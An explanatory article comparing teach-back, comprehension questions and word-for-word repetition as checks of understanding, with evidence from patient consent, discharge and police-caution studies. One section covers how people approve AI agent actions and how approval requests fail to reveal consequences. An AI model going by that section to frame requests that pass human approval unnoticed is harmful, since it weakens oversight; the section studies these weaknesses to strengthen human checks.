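# Teach-back and comprehension questions compared with word-for-word repetition

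## What are the ways to check that someone has understood?

In a check of understanding, the person who receives a message shows that they have understood it before they act on it. Nurses check a patient's understanding before the patient goes home with a new medicine, and police officers check a suspect's understanding before questioning them. The same need arises when a person has to approve an action that an AI system proposes. The receiver can repeat or copy the message word for word, explain it in their own words, or answer questions about it. These checks require different kinds of thinking, and someone who passes one might well fail another.

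### Why "Do you understand?" is a poor check

Asking people directly whether they understand is common and quicker than any of these methods, but the answer is nearly always yes. The teach-back *Tool*, a guidance sheet from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives two reasons why patients say yes when they do not understand. Some only think they understand, and others are embarrassed to admit they are confused.

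Some of the clearest evidence that people can wrongly believe they have understood comes from the police caution, the statement about the right to silence that officers read to a suspect before an interview. Fenner, Gudjonsson and Clare (2002), in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales) among suspects*, tested 30 suspects in police detention and 24 people at a job centre in the same area, matched to the suspects for intellectual ability. After hearing the caution as the police would deliver it, 52 of the 54 claimed to have understood it fully, but none of them had. Even when they heard it one sentence at a time, only six participants could explain all of it.

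Results were similar for better-educated listeners in easier conditions. Kidd and Sullivan (2014), in *Awareness and comprehension of the right to silence in Queensland, Australia*, read the Queensland caution slowly to 140 university students while showing the text on a screen. All but one said they understood. When the students wrote the caution in their own words, they reproduced on average nine of its 34 concepts. That score probably understates their understanding, because the 34 concepts include fragments such as "I must tell you" and "or speak", which any sensible paraphrase would drop. Fewer than half the students wrote down the right to remain silent, although 70% had named it before hearing the caution, so some evidently left out things they knew. Fenner and colleagues also applied a strict standard, full understanding, which a person can miss while grasping a good deal.

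In both experiments, almost everyone answered yes to the yes/no question, whatever they had grasped, so the answer cannot separate those who understood from those who did not. Neither experiment shows that the listeners understood nothing. *An analysis of how the police 'caution' is presented to juvenile suspects*, which covers recordings of 38 cautions from 31 real interviews in England, similarly reports that the young suspects often claimed an understanding they could not demonstrate.

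Embarrassment is harder to measure because embarrassed people are hiding something. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults in two online samples. In the two samples, 31.8% and 24.3% said they had at some time avoided telling a clinician that they did not understand the clinician's instructions. Respondents gave embarrassment as a reason for 60.9% and 49.9% of the things they had withheld, but those figures pool seven kinds of information, including poor diet and lack of exercise, so it is unclear how much of the silence about misunderstanding comes from embarrassment. Shame does seem to be common among patients who find reading difficult. Okuhara, Okada and Yokota (2026), in *Role of Shame and Concealment in Patient-Provider Communication*, cite an earlier study in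 which nearly 40% of those who acknowledged reading difficulties felt ashamed of them and 19% had never told anyone. Lyons and Dolezal (2023), in *Shame, health literacy and consent*, argue that such shame can weaken a patient's consent to treatment, because the patient will not reveal the gap in understanding that the doctor needs to fill. They concede that hardly anyone has studied this effect directly.

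The two causes need different remedies. An embarrassed patient knows they haven't understood something, and might admit it if asked more kindly or privately. A patient who wrongly believes they understand will sincerely say yes however kindly they are asked. Only a task that tests understanding without relying on the patient's own opinion can help this patient, which is why AHRQ tells clinicians to avoid "Do you understand?" and "Does that make sense?" altogether. British police have also moved in this direction. In every UK interview that *Confession to Make* examines in its comparison of British and American police questioning, officers had the suspect describe what each of the caution's three parts means.

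### What a correct response shows

*Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension* describes three levels at which a reader can hold a text in mind, which are useful for sorting the ways to check understanding. The surface representation is the exact words. The textbase is the meaning of those words and clauses. The situation model is a mental picture of the situation the text describes.

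Someone with the surface representation of the instruction "one tablet twice a day with food" can recite it. Someone with the textbase knows that they must take two tablets a day, at meals. Someone with a situation model can work out that a box of 28 will last two weeks, and that a person who never eats breakfast will have to change a habit. Psychologists write separate questions for each level. The test in *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity on the Comprehension and Memorization* has two questions about a text's wording, two about its meaning and two that require an inference.

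Verbatim repetition means saying, typing or copying the exact words or characters of a message. A correct repetition shows that the person received the words, but not necessarily that they understood them, since a person can copy a sentence in a language they cannot read. AHRQ warns clinicians that patients who parrot an explanation may not have understood it. Even people who have known the words for a long time may not be able to explain them. Kidd and Sullivan describe a 1998 British experiment in which police officers, whose job includes giving the caution, had to explain it. They report that only 48% of the officers explained all three sentences correctly after hearing the whole caution. The figure rose to 86% when the officers had the text in front of them and took it one sentence at a time, so memory and mental load may explain much of the shortfall, though about one officer in seven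 still failed.

Paraphrase means stating the content of a message in different words. A correct paraphrase is evidence that the person formed a meaning, because they needed one to restate. Teach-back is a clinical routine that relies on paraphrase. The patient explains what they have just heard, and the clinician corrects any errors and asks again. AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings* describes it as "more than repeating what they heard". But the evidence can be weak. A patient could produce "One pill, two times daily, with a meal" by swapping synonyms. A paraphrase can also be accurate but omit the one point that determines the decision, because the speaker chooses what to include.

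A comprehension question asks what a message means and has an answer that can be checked. What a correct answer shows depends on the question. "How many times a day?" hardly requires more than the wording, whereas "How long will the box last?" requires an inference. Consequence questions matter most for decisions. They ask what will be true after an action, and the message need not state the answer. Clinicians already ask some of these. AHRQ's sample questions for informed consent include "What can't you do while taking this medicine?" and a request to say what will happen if the patient goes ahead with a procedure. The patient replies in their own words, so a good teach-back may contain consequence questions, and the two checks overlap more than their definitions suggest.

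Unlike paraphrase, questions check only the points the questioner chooses, so they miss misunderstandings about anything else. A person can also guess the right answer, especially to a yes-or-no question.

Someone who understands may still explain badly because of poor memory or poor command of the language. Partly for this reason, AHRQ lets patients consult a handout during teach-back, provided that they do not read it aloud word for word. A correct response also does not guarantee correct action. According to the same guidance, many patients who correctly state when and how much medicine to take make mistakes when a clinician asks them to demonstrate the dose.

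### Four things a check may be for

People who disagree about the best check often want it to do different jobs. One job is to get a person to look at the message at all. Copying makes them look at every character, though they may be thinking about something else. Another job is to confirm exact data, such as a dose, a telephone number or a file name. Repetition is clearly the right tool for this, because a paraphrase such as "a small dose" would omit the detail that needs confirming.

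Detecting a misunderstanding and repairing it are separate tasks. To repair it, somebody has to notice the error and explain again, preferably in a new way. A paediatric clinician quoted by AHRQ asked a mother what she was going to do when she got home, and the mother could not repeat any of the instructions. After the clinician explained them again, she could. If the clinician had only asked "Do you understand?", the mother would very likely have said yes.

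Some checks detect misunderstanding but don't correct it. The experiments on the police caution found a great deal of misunderstanding, but their purpose was to measure it. A computer dialog that makes the user type a file name before deleting the file confirms a piece of data, and a user who gets it wrong can only type it again. A test with feedback both detects and corrects misunderstanding, because somebody corrects the wrong answers and usually allows a second attempt. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence. If patients know more after teach-back, they may have learned from explaining the information themselves, or from hearing it explained again when the first explanation had failed.

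### Approving what an AI agent proposes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) say agents usually consist of a language model joined to ordinary software that can call and execute external tools. Because a mistaken action can do real damage, many agents pause before acting and show an approval request. This message describes the action, and a person, called the approver, allows or refuses it. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them, including the coding agent Codex and the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, relied on approval requests at least some of the time.

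An "Allow" button is a kind of yes/no question. It records a decision without checking whether the person understood what they were approving. An approver alone at a screen has less reason to be embarrassed than a patient facing a doctor, but can be just as mistaken about what they have understood, and the request often gives little help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that users have to judge consequences such as deletion or publication from technical tool names that do not express them. Of 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, 31 involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the actions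 were approved automatically and no person reviewed them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how well people handle a conventional request, which briefly describes only the next step. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule because its contents came from the raw invoices.

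Twenty volunteers saw requests in this conventional form. They approved 66 of the 120 requests that they should have refused, an unsafe approval rate of 55.0%, and 110 of the 120 that they should have allowed, a legitimate approval rate of 91.7%. Both rates are necessary because an approver who refused everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but would be of no use. The volunteers answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because the group was small, the analysis was exploratory, and half of the requests were harmful, a far higher share than most users would meet. The results do suggest that approvers could partly tell harmful requests from legitimate ones but missed a great deal.

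A hypothetical example shows how the checks differ. A company has assigned an agent to reduce its storage costs. In June the agent asks for permission to delete all database snapshots older than 90 days from a store called prod-eu. A snapshot is a saved copy of a database at one moment, which engineers can use to restore lost data. The request doesn't mention that a few of the old snapshots hold the only copy of one customer's January records, which the company removed from the live database in February.

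An approver has to retype the request before the "Allow" button will work. She types it correctly, including the "90" and the hyphen in "prod-eu", and the deletion goes ahead. If the agent had mistakenly written 9 days or named the wrong store, retyping the request might have made her notice.

Another approver has to explain the request in his own words. He writes, "it clears out old backups to save money". This is a fair summary, and its main omissions are the store name and the cut-off. He has understood the message, but he doesn't know a fact that the message leaves out, and the deletion goes ahead here too.

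The remaining approver has to answer whether the company could still restore that customer's January data after this deletion. She can't get the answer from the wording of the request, so she must find out what the old snapshots contain or admit that she doesn't know. Either way, she has a reason to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, suggests that users care about this question, since the software practitioners in it wanted to know whether they could undo an agent's action. They also understood agents mainly through what they could see, and the loss of the January records isn't visible in the request.

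She could still guess "yes", and then the question protects the records only if the system has the right answer and stops when hers is wrong. She also had an advantage over the other two because her question mentioned the customer. A person or a program had to know that those records were at risk before asking about them. If the question had been "Which snapshots will this delete?", she could have correctly answered "those older than 90 days" and still lost the data.

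## How is teach-back carried out?

In teach-back, someone who knows the right answer, usually a doctor or nurse, listens to the explanation and corrects it. The approver in the storage example explained the request in his own words, but he had nobody to tell him what was missing. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022) note in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* that medicine has no standard working definition of the method. Most versions still follow the same cycle: explain, ask, listen, correct and ask again.

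### The steps

The clinician first chooses what to check. Bodenheimer (2018), in *Teach-Back*, suggests using the method only for the most important details, such as how to take a medicine. Choosing these details in advance also gives the clinician something to compare the patient's answer with.

The clinician explains a small amount in plain language and checks that the patient understands it before moving on. AHRQ calls this "Chunk and Check". A patient asked to explain the whole visit at the end may fail simply because there was too much to remember.

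The request usually has two parts. The explainer first takes responsibility for being clear, for example by saying "I want to make sure I explained correctly," and then asks an open question, which the patient can't answer with yes or no. Bodenheimer's sample wording combines both in one sentence: "Just to be sure I was clear, how will you take your new medicine?" AHRQ also suggests asking, "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" The opening statement lets an embarrassed patient get something wrong without having to take the blame.

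While the patient answers, the clinician listens for the key points. *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* describes a case that shows why it matters which points the clinician asks about. A doctor told a diabetic patient who was taking glipizide to add metformin twice a day. Three months later, the patient's blood sugar was still high. He had thought the doctor wanted him to stop the glipizide.

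The doctor later thought that teach-back could have helped, but the wording of the question would have mattered. If the doctor had asked "How will you take the metformin?", the patient could have correctly said "twice a day", and the mistake would have stayed hidden. Asking "Which diabetes medicines will you be taking from tomorrow?" would probably have exposed it, provided the doctor noticed that the answer left out glipizide.

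If the patient gets something wrong or leaves it out, the clinician explains it again in different words, because the first explanation didn't work. Pfizer's *Verbal Communication*, a guidance page from the drug company, suggests opening with "I must not have explained that very well." The doctor in the diabetes case might have gone on, "The new pill doesn't replace the old one. You'll be taking both." The clinician then asks the patient to explain again, to check whether they understood the correction. This continues until the patient's explanation is right, which clinicians call "closing the loop".

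Teach-back may also improve the clinician's first explanation, because the clinician knows the check is coming. Darren DeWalt, a physician who co-wrote AHRQ's toolkit, told American Medical News (2012) that clinicians who hold themselves accountable for a patient's understanding explain things better the first time, though this is one practitioner's opinion.

For physical skills, clinicians use a variant called "show-me", in which the patient demonstrates the task instead of explaining it, because patients who explain a task correctly may still do it wrong. Pfizer's wording is "Please show me how you would use this inhaler." For a blood thinner, AHRQ suggests handing the patient some pills and asking them to show how they would take them. The clinician watches, corrects any mistakes and asks for another demonstration.

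### A scripted version for surgical consent

To test teach-back, researchers have to standardize its wording. In *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022) wrote two endings for a role-played conversation about gallbladder removal.

| Control ending | Teach-back ending |
|---|---|
| Ask what questions the patient has | Say "I want to make sure I explained this to you well" and ask the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words |
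| Answer the questions | Listen, and thank the patient |
| | Clarify key points and make specific corrections |
| | Ask the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives again |
| | Listen, thank the patient and clear up any final misunderstandings |
| Ask "Do you consent to the procedure?" | Ask "Do you consent to the procedure?" |

The teach-back script differs from the general procedure in two ways. First, the clinician clarifies the key points whatever the patient has said, so even someone who answered perfectly hears part of the explanation twice. This makes the conversations easier to compare, but it mixes the check with extra teaching. Second, the script stops after two attempts. A patient who is still wrong the second time hears one more correction and then the consent question, with no further check. The decision can therefore go ahead even if the patient never answers correctly.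 AHRQ's instruction to repeat the cycle until the patient gets it right comes much closer to making a correct answer a requirement.

### Where the method came from

The word "teachback" was in use in British research on learning by the 1970s. Gordon Pask, who built machines for teaching and for studying how people learn, developed conversation theory, which treats learning as a dialogue with another person or a machine. In this theory, a concept is a procedure the learner can carry out, and a memory is a procedure for reproducing the concept. Pask therefore counted a topic as understood only when the learner could both explain it and derive it from other topics. One of his methods for ensuring this was teachback, in which the student explained the material aloud.

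Pask (1976), in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, also describes a dummy version, which he called "ineffective teachback". The students followed much the same procedure but had to meet a looser standard of correct response instead of showing understanding. In an earlier experiment that he summarises, students who did real teachback averaged more than 25 out of 30 on a later retention test, against about 16 for those who did the dummy version. Each group had fewer than ten students, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison is still useful because both groups did a form of teachback and differed in what counted as a good enough answer.

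It is unclear whether doctors took the method from Pask. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019), a study of medical teach-back, cites 48 works, none by Pask. Medicine also had its own precedent, an article in which Bertakis reported that patients who repeated information in their own words retained more of it and were more satisfied with their physicians. Kemp, Floyd and colleagues (2008), in *Patients Prefer the Method of “Tell Back-Collaborative Inquiry” to Assess Understanding*, searched several databases for advice on checking patients' understanding and found only this earlier article.

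*Closing the loop* (2003), by Dean Schillinger and colleagues, measured how often doctors made such checks. At a public hospital in San Francisco, the researchers recorded visits between 38 doctors and 74 diabetic patients who had difficulty with health information. The doctors checked recall or comprehension in 12 of 61 visits, and for 15 of the 124 new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors checked were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but the estimate was very imprecise, and the study cannot show that checking was the cause because it only observed ordinary visits.

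Only some of the physicians used teach-back in the strict sense. *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), UCSF's announcement of the study, reports that some physicians asked patients to respond to new information, while others asked them to restate or "teach back" their instructions.

The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses voluntary standards for health care, brought teach-back into informed consent. It evaluated the practice at four hospitals in 2004 and produced a guide for clinicians. A March 2006 summary from the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, quotes the Forum's recommendation that providers ask each patient or legal surrogate "to recount what he or she has been told". The quoted sentence doesn't mention correction or a second attempt, and a patient could satisfy it by repeating the surgeon's phrases. AHRQ lists two other US organisations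 that recommend teach-back for consent: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Leapfrog Group, which rates their safety.

### Claimed and observed use

These endorsements have not made teach-back routine, and clinicians are poor judges of how often they use it. Feinberg and colleagues studied 16 residents, doctors still in specialist training, at two clinics near Atlanta. The residents completed a questionnaire about their habits, and the researchers recorded five of each resident's patient visits. According to the paper, the residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time. They used it in two of the 80 recorded visits, or 2.5%.

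The 60% figure is less precise than it looks, because the questionnaire offered only four answers about frequency (never, some, many or all patient visits) and didn't measure a percentage. The 2.5% figure is more reliable but, if anything, too high. The residents knew about the recordings, and the researchers' examples of teach-back included "Can you repeat what I told you about your medicine?", which a patient could answer by repeating the words without understanding them.

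The residents then attended an hour's training, with videos, sample phrases and a discussion of the first results. In the following three months they used teach-back in 41 of 78 recorded visits, or 53%. Six of the 16 residents never used it in a recorded visit. The study had no untrained comparison group. The residents also knew by then what the researchers were listening for, so they may well have used teach-back less often in unrecorded visits.

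Other studies also found that fewer clinicians use teach-back than say they do. Bodenheimer cites one in which 48% of residents said they usually or always used teach-back, but observers found that 22% did. In another, 59% of primary care physicians said they used it when explaining bowel cancer screening, but the observed figure was 11%.

Part of the gap may arise because some people count asking "Any questions?" as a check of understanding. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of staff who recruit people into medical research said they confirmed participants' understanding. Most of them did so by asking whether the participant had any questions, and only 35% reported using teach-back or something like it.

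Bodenheimer blames the low use of teach-back on lack of training, fear of offending patients and worry about time. The worry about time looks exaggerated. He estimates that teach-back takes one or two minutes, Feinberg and colleagues found no significant difference in the length of visits, and UCSF reported that checking did not require longer visits. Often it is enough to check one fact. In an example from Kemp and colleagues, a patient with strep throat need only say how long to take the antibiotic.

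Clinicians seem to find it hard to change how they talk to patients. For *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, Mälstam, Ytterberg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 clinicians and four managers from hospital wards and rehabilitation teams in Stockholm, and observed 11 conversations with patients. Staff found the method easy to understand but said it clashed with how they were used to working. In one conversation, a trained clinician hesitated, looked at her notes and then asked whether the patient had any questions, instead of asking for a summary. Several wanted feedback on their attempts but rarely got it. Others kept using teach-back after an "aha" moment, when a patient's answer revealed a gap in understanding they hadn't suspected.

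### What goes wrong when clinicians do ask

The two uses of teach-back that Feinberg and colleagues recorded before the training show how easily residents can end up asking patients for the doctor's words instead of their own. One resident asked, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?" The other asked, "How did I say take it?" The second resident also began a question with "how many pills are you not supposed to…", and the patient finished it with "Not more than two a day." The patient supplied the number, but the resident had already revealed that there was a limit.

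Clinicians can also accept a poor answer. The first resident asked what the patient should do when a very mild headache starts. The reply switched between mild and severe headaches, and mentioned taking Tylenol "like 3 times" and moving on to "the other medication". The paper treats this as a correct repetition. The answer may have been clear in the room, but on the page it seems to have needed another question.

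After the residents' training, two patients responded to teach-back with "I'm good" and "Everything is good", which explain nothing. Feinberg and colleagues report that all the other patients answered correctly, so the residents never had to deal with a misunderstanding. Their study is good evidence that an hour's training can get doctors to ask for teach-back, but it can't show whether those doctors would have corrected a wrong answer and asked again.

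Tone is another problem. The doctor with the diabetic patient worried that clinicians sound condescending when they say "Tell me what I just told you." Kemp and colleagues tested patients' reactions to different wordings in 100 adults from the waiting rooms of two family practices in Tennessee. The participants watched a film in which an actor playing a doctor explained a blood clot in the leg and its treatment, then checked their understanding in three ways, in varying order. They rated each way on two 15-centimetre lines, one for how much they would like their own doctor to ask like that and one for how well they thought it would show whether they "get it".

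| Way of asking | What the doctor says | Liking (0–15) | Perceived effectiveness (0–15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "I've given you a lot of information. Do you understand?" | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Directive | Stresses following her instructions exactly, then asks "What do you understand?" | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Collaborative | Acknowledges the patient's worry and the amount of information, then says "It would be helpful to me to hear your understanding" | 12.0 | 11.4 |

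The collaborative wording did clearly best on both scales. The directive wording did no better than the yes/no question, although it is also an open request for the patient's understanding. The experiment therefore shows that patients strongly prefer teach-back to "Do you understand?" only when the wording is collaborative, although Bodenheimer cites it as showing this for teach-back in general.

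It is hard to say which part of the collaborative wording people liked. Unlike the directive version, it expresses sympathy and presents the answer as a favour to the doctor. The mention of "a lot of information" is unlikely to explain the result on its own, because the yes/no version included it too. All the participants came from one region, and nearly all were white. A gentler wording would matter most when patients risk being wrong in front of the doctor, but none of the participants had to answer her.

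## Does teach-back improve what patients understand and do?

Patients who go through teach-back usually answer more questions correctly straight afterwards than patients who don't. The gain varies widely between studies, and it had often shrunk or disappeared when researchers tested patients again later. There is also some evidence that people act more safely after teach-back, especially parents giving medicine to children, but most of it comes from programmes that combined teach-back with other measures.

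### Consent to surgery

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest trial of teach-back for consent, which took place at seven medical centres of the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers randomly assigned 575 patients who were waiting for carotid endarterectomy (clearing an artery in the neck), gallbladder removal, prostate removal or hip replacement. All of them went through the hospitals' usual computer-based consent process, but for 276 patients the computer also prompted the clinician to ask about the key points before the patient could sign.

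The trial's "repeat back" step was a form of teach-back, although its name suggests verbatim repetition. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014), a second analysis of the same patients, explains that patients had to state the key elements in their own words. They could not sign until they had done so satisfactorily.

On a questionnaire given immediately afterwards, the teach-back group averaged 71.4% and the others 68.2%. The questionnaire had 23 to 26 questions, depending on the operation, so the gain was less than one extra correct answer per patient. It was largest for carotid surgery (73.4% against 67.7%). Clinicians spent 2.6 minutes longer on each consent and were neutral to slightly favourable about the extra step.

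Patients who had passed the check still got nearly three in ten questions wrong on the questionnaire. The questionnaire may have covered details that the check left out. Clinicians may also have accepted weak answers, since they judged the answers themselves and presumably wanted to get the form signed.

Patients' own ratings of the consent process differed little between the groups. Prochazka and colleagues report that 69% of the teach-back group and 67% of the other patients strongly agreed that the consent was easy to understand. Only one of seven such comparisons showed a clear difference. In the teach-back group, 80% strongly agreed that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69% of the other patients.

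*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports a somewhat larger gain in role-played gallbladder consultations, but with only 34 volunteers. Those who did teach-back averaged 8.35 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 7.38 for the others. Guessing would score about 5. The hardest question was whether diarrhoea or stool changes are common after the operation. Only five volunteers correctly answered that they are, and all five had done teach-back.

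Neither experiment shows that better understanding leads to better decisions. In the Veterans trial, ratings of decision quality were similar in both groups. The gallbladder volunteers were told to say yes when the "surgeon" asked for consent, so nobody could change their mind.

Teach-back also lengthened the gallbladder consultations by about two and a half minutes, so some of its benefit could come from the longer conversation. Urology Times reports that Fink and his colleagues also found that patients understood their operation better when the consent discussion lasted 15 to 30 minutes.

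### Going home from the emergency department

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, found a much larger effect at a hospital in Delft, the Netherlands. They followed 239 patients who went home from the emergency department in the usual way, then trained the nurses in teach-back and followed another 244. After the doctor had finished with a patient in the second group, a nurse used teach-back to go over the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and return precautions (symptoms that should bring the patient back to a doctor).

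A researcher then asked the patients in both groups about the same four topics, and asked them again by telephone two to four days later.

| Patients with incomplete understanding of at least one topic | Usual discharge | Teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| After two to four days | 53.1% | 34.1% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 37 percentage points to 19 within days. A 19-point difference would still be a large benefit for an average of 1 minute and 39 seconds of a nurse's time.

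The immediate result probably overstates the benefit of teach-back. The teach-back patients had practised the same four answers a few minutes earlier and been corrected, whereas the others were answering for the first time. The telephone result is a better guide, because by then everyone had answered the researcher's questions once. The standard was also strict. Patients in the usual-discharge group averaged 3.72 on a four-point scale, against 3.95 with teach-back, so many of those who failed must have fallen only slightly short.

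The study was not randomized or blinded, so the researchers knew which patients had done teach-back when they scored the answers. The two groups also differed in some ways. For instance, 68% of usual-discharge patients went home at busy times of day, compared with 44% of teach-back patients, but busy times had no significant effect on scores in the adjusted analysis.

Doctors mentioned return precautions to only 63% of the patients, though the nurse who put on the cast may have told some of the others. The researchers only asked patients about topics the doctor had covered, so patients whose doctor hadn't said when to come back were not tested on it. Teach-back checks whether someone has understood what they were told, so it can miss an important omission, as in the storage example, where the approver accurately summarised a request that left out the customer's records.

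A randomized trial supports the Delft result, at least in the short term. *Teach-back: A systematic review of implementation and impacts* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) describes a US trial by Griffey and colleagues of 408 emergency patients with low health literacy, meaning that they found health information hard to understand and use. Patients who received teach-back understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions better than those who received standard care. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the trial tested patients immediately after discharge and found no significant difference on other topics.

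Another American study tested patients 6 to 30 hours after they had left. Those who had done teach-back recalled 82.1% of their instructions, against 70.0% for the others. This is encouraging, but the patients could look at written instructions during the test and the study wasn't randomized.

*Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies of teach-back and reports better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction. In one of the seven, patients found the method "condescending". The Veterans trial and Griffey and colleagues found no drop in satisfaction, so the wording may have made the difference here too.

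### Comparison with other ways of teaching

Doing better than ordinary care is a weak test of teach-back, because almost any extra teaching might do it. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers tested 60 ways of improving patients' understanding during consent, in 52 controlled studies. Written materials significantly improved understanding in 6 of 14 cases, audiovisual aids such as videos and diagrams in 15 of 27, and interactive computer programs in 11 of 13. A conversation with teach-back or a test with feedback did so in all three cases.

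Three successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and none of the 52 studies had a low risk of bias in its measure of understanding. Counting successes also hides how much they differed. One of the three, the Veterans trial, had a gain of 3.2 percentage points.

Another was a Finnish trial of a test with feedback, in 100 patients waiting for surgery on a narrowed spinal canal. One group took a knowledge test, received a corrected copy and discussed it with a nurse by telephone. When they arrived at the hospital, these patients averaged 21.6 out of 27 on a knowledge test, against 15.4 for those who had only the routine education, a difference of about 23 percentage points. Six months later the gap remained, at 20.3 against 14.6. The method took about 21 extra minutes per patient, roughly eight times as long as the step in the Veterans trial, so the two results can't show whether testing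 works better than teach-back.

The remaining case compares teach-back more directly with another teaching method. American doctors divided 99 patients awaiting spinal injections into three groups. The first had the standard consent discussion. The second, the teach-back group, also had to repeat back 12 key points without error before the consent was complete. The third looked at diagrams of the same 12 points. Teach-back and the diagrams both clearly beat standard consent, with average scores of 7.4 and 7.3 out of 10, compared with 5.5.

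Two reviews describe further comparisons of teach-back with other kinds of education. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 studies, mostly of heart failure. The table gives four comparisons from these reviews and one from Talevski and colleagues.

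| Who took part | Teach-back compared with | Result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 adults with type 2 diabetes | Education without teach-back | Better recall immediately, no better after two weeks | Talevski and colleagues |
| 85 caregivers learning how much toothpaste to use for a child | The same visual aids without teach-back | No significant difference in the amount used | Şenol and colleagues |
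| 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers, in three groups | Multimedia education | No significant difference in self-care | Şenol and colleagues |
| Adults with heart failure | Visual education | Better medication adherence at six weeks | Rosa and colleagues |
| Adults with high blood pressure | Motivational interviewing, a counselling method | Smaller improvement in adherence at two months | Rosa and colleagues |

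The first two comparisons come closest to isolating teach-back, because it was the main difference between the groups. Neither showed a lasting advantage, but both could have missed a modest benefit, and Talevski and colleagues rate the diabetes study as weak. The heart failure result favours teach-back and the blood pressure result goes against it. Overall, teach-back seems a reasonable way to teach patients, but it isn't clearly better than other methods that take some effort.

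Şenol and colleagues report similar results from a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their caregivers. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of teach-back on knowledge. It found improvements in health behaviours and in self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can manage their own care, but the certainty of that evidence was low or very low.

### What people do afterwards

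The best evidence that teach-back programmes change behaviour comes from two randomized trials, described by Şenol and colleagues, in which researchers watched parents measure liquid medicine for children. In one, 5.4% of parents in the programme measured a dose of a daily medicine that was more than 20% away from the prescribed amount, compared with 47.8% of those who had standard counselling. In the other trial, which counted any dosing error, the figures were 30.4% and 54.2%.

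Şenol and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain, higher than for any other outcome in their review. But both programmes also gave parents picture-based instructions and showed them how to measure the dose, and the first included a standard dosing tool. A marked syringe could prevent many errors even without teach-back.

In the second trial, 79% of parents in the programme group could name at least two side effects, compared with 19% of the other parents. But the groups didn't differ significantly in knowing how often to give the medicine, which also matters for giving it safely.

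A second round of teach-back can correct inhaler mistakes that remain after the first. In a study that Talevski and colleagues describe, 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease learned to use an inhaler through teach-back. After one round, 86% used it correctly and about six patients still did not. After a second round, all of them used it correctly. The study had no comparison group, but a randomized trial with 99 patients found better inhaler technique after teach-back than after usual care.

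In adults with heart disease, Rosa and colleagues found fairly consistent improvements in self-care, such as keeping to a treatment plan and responding to symptoms. Researchers mostly measured these with questionnaires, so patients who had just received more attention from a nurse may have given more favourable answers.

People can also keep doing what they were taught after they have forgotten the reason for it. In one study in the same review, patients learned to check their own pulse for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Immediately after the teaching, 93% could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later only 44.7% could, yet 94.7% were still checking their pulse every day. Such a habit works well for a task that stays the same, but it would not help much with a new decision that depends on the forgotten facts.

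### Returning to hospital

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Discharge Education With the Teach-Back Method on 30-Day Readmission*, combined three studies of readmission, meaning that a patient has to return to the hospital within 30 days of going home. The odds of readmission, which are the number of patients who return divided by the number who don't, were 45% lower with teach-back (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.91).

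Oh and colleagues describe this as a 45% reduction in readmission, which slightly overstates it. If 25 of every 100 patients return under usual care, the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.55 gives odds of 0.18, or between 15 and 16 patients in every 100, which is a fall of about 38% in the rate. With the same starting point, the confidence interval runs from about 10 to 23 patients in every 100.

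That would still be a remarkable result for a brief conversation, which is a reason to doubt it. The studies had a high risk of selection bias, meaning the patients who received teach-back may have differed from the others from the start. Oh and colleagues call for randomized trials.

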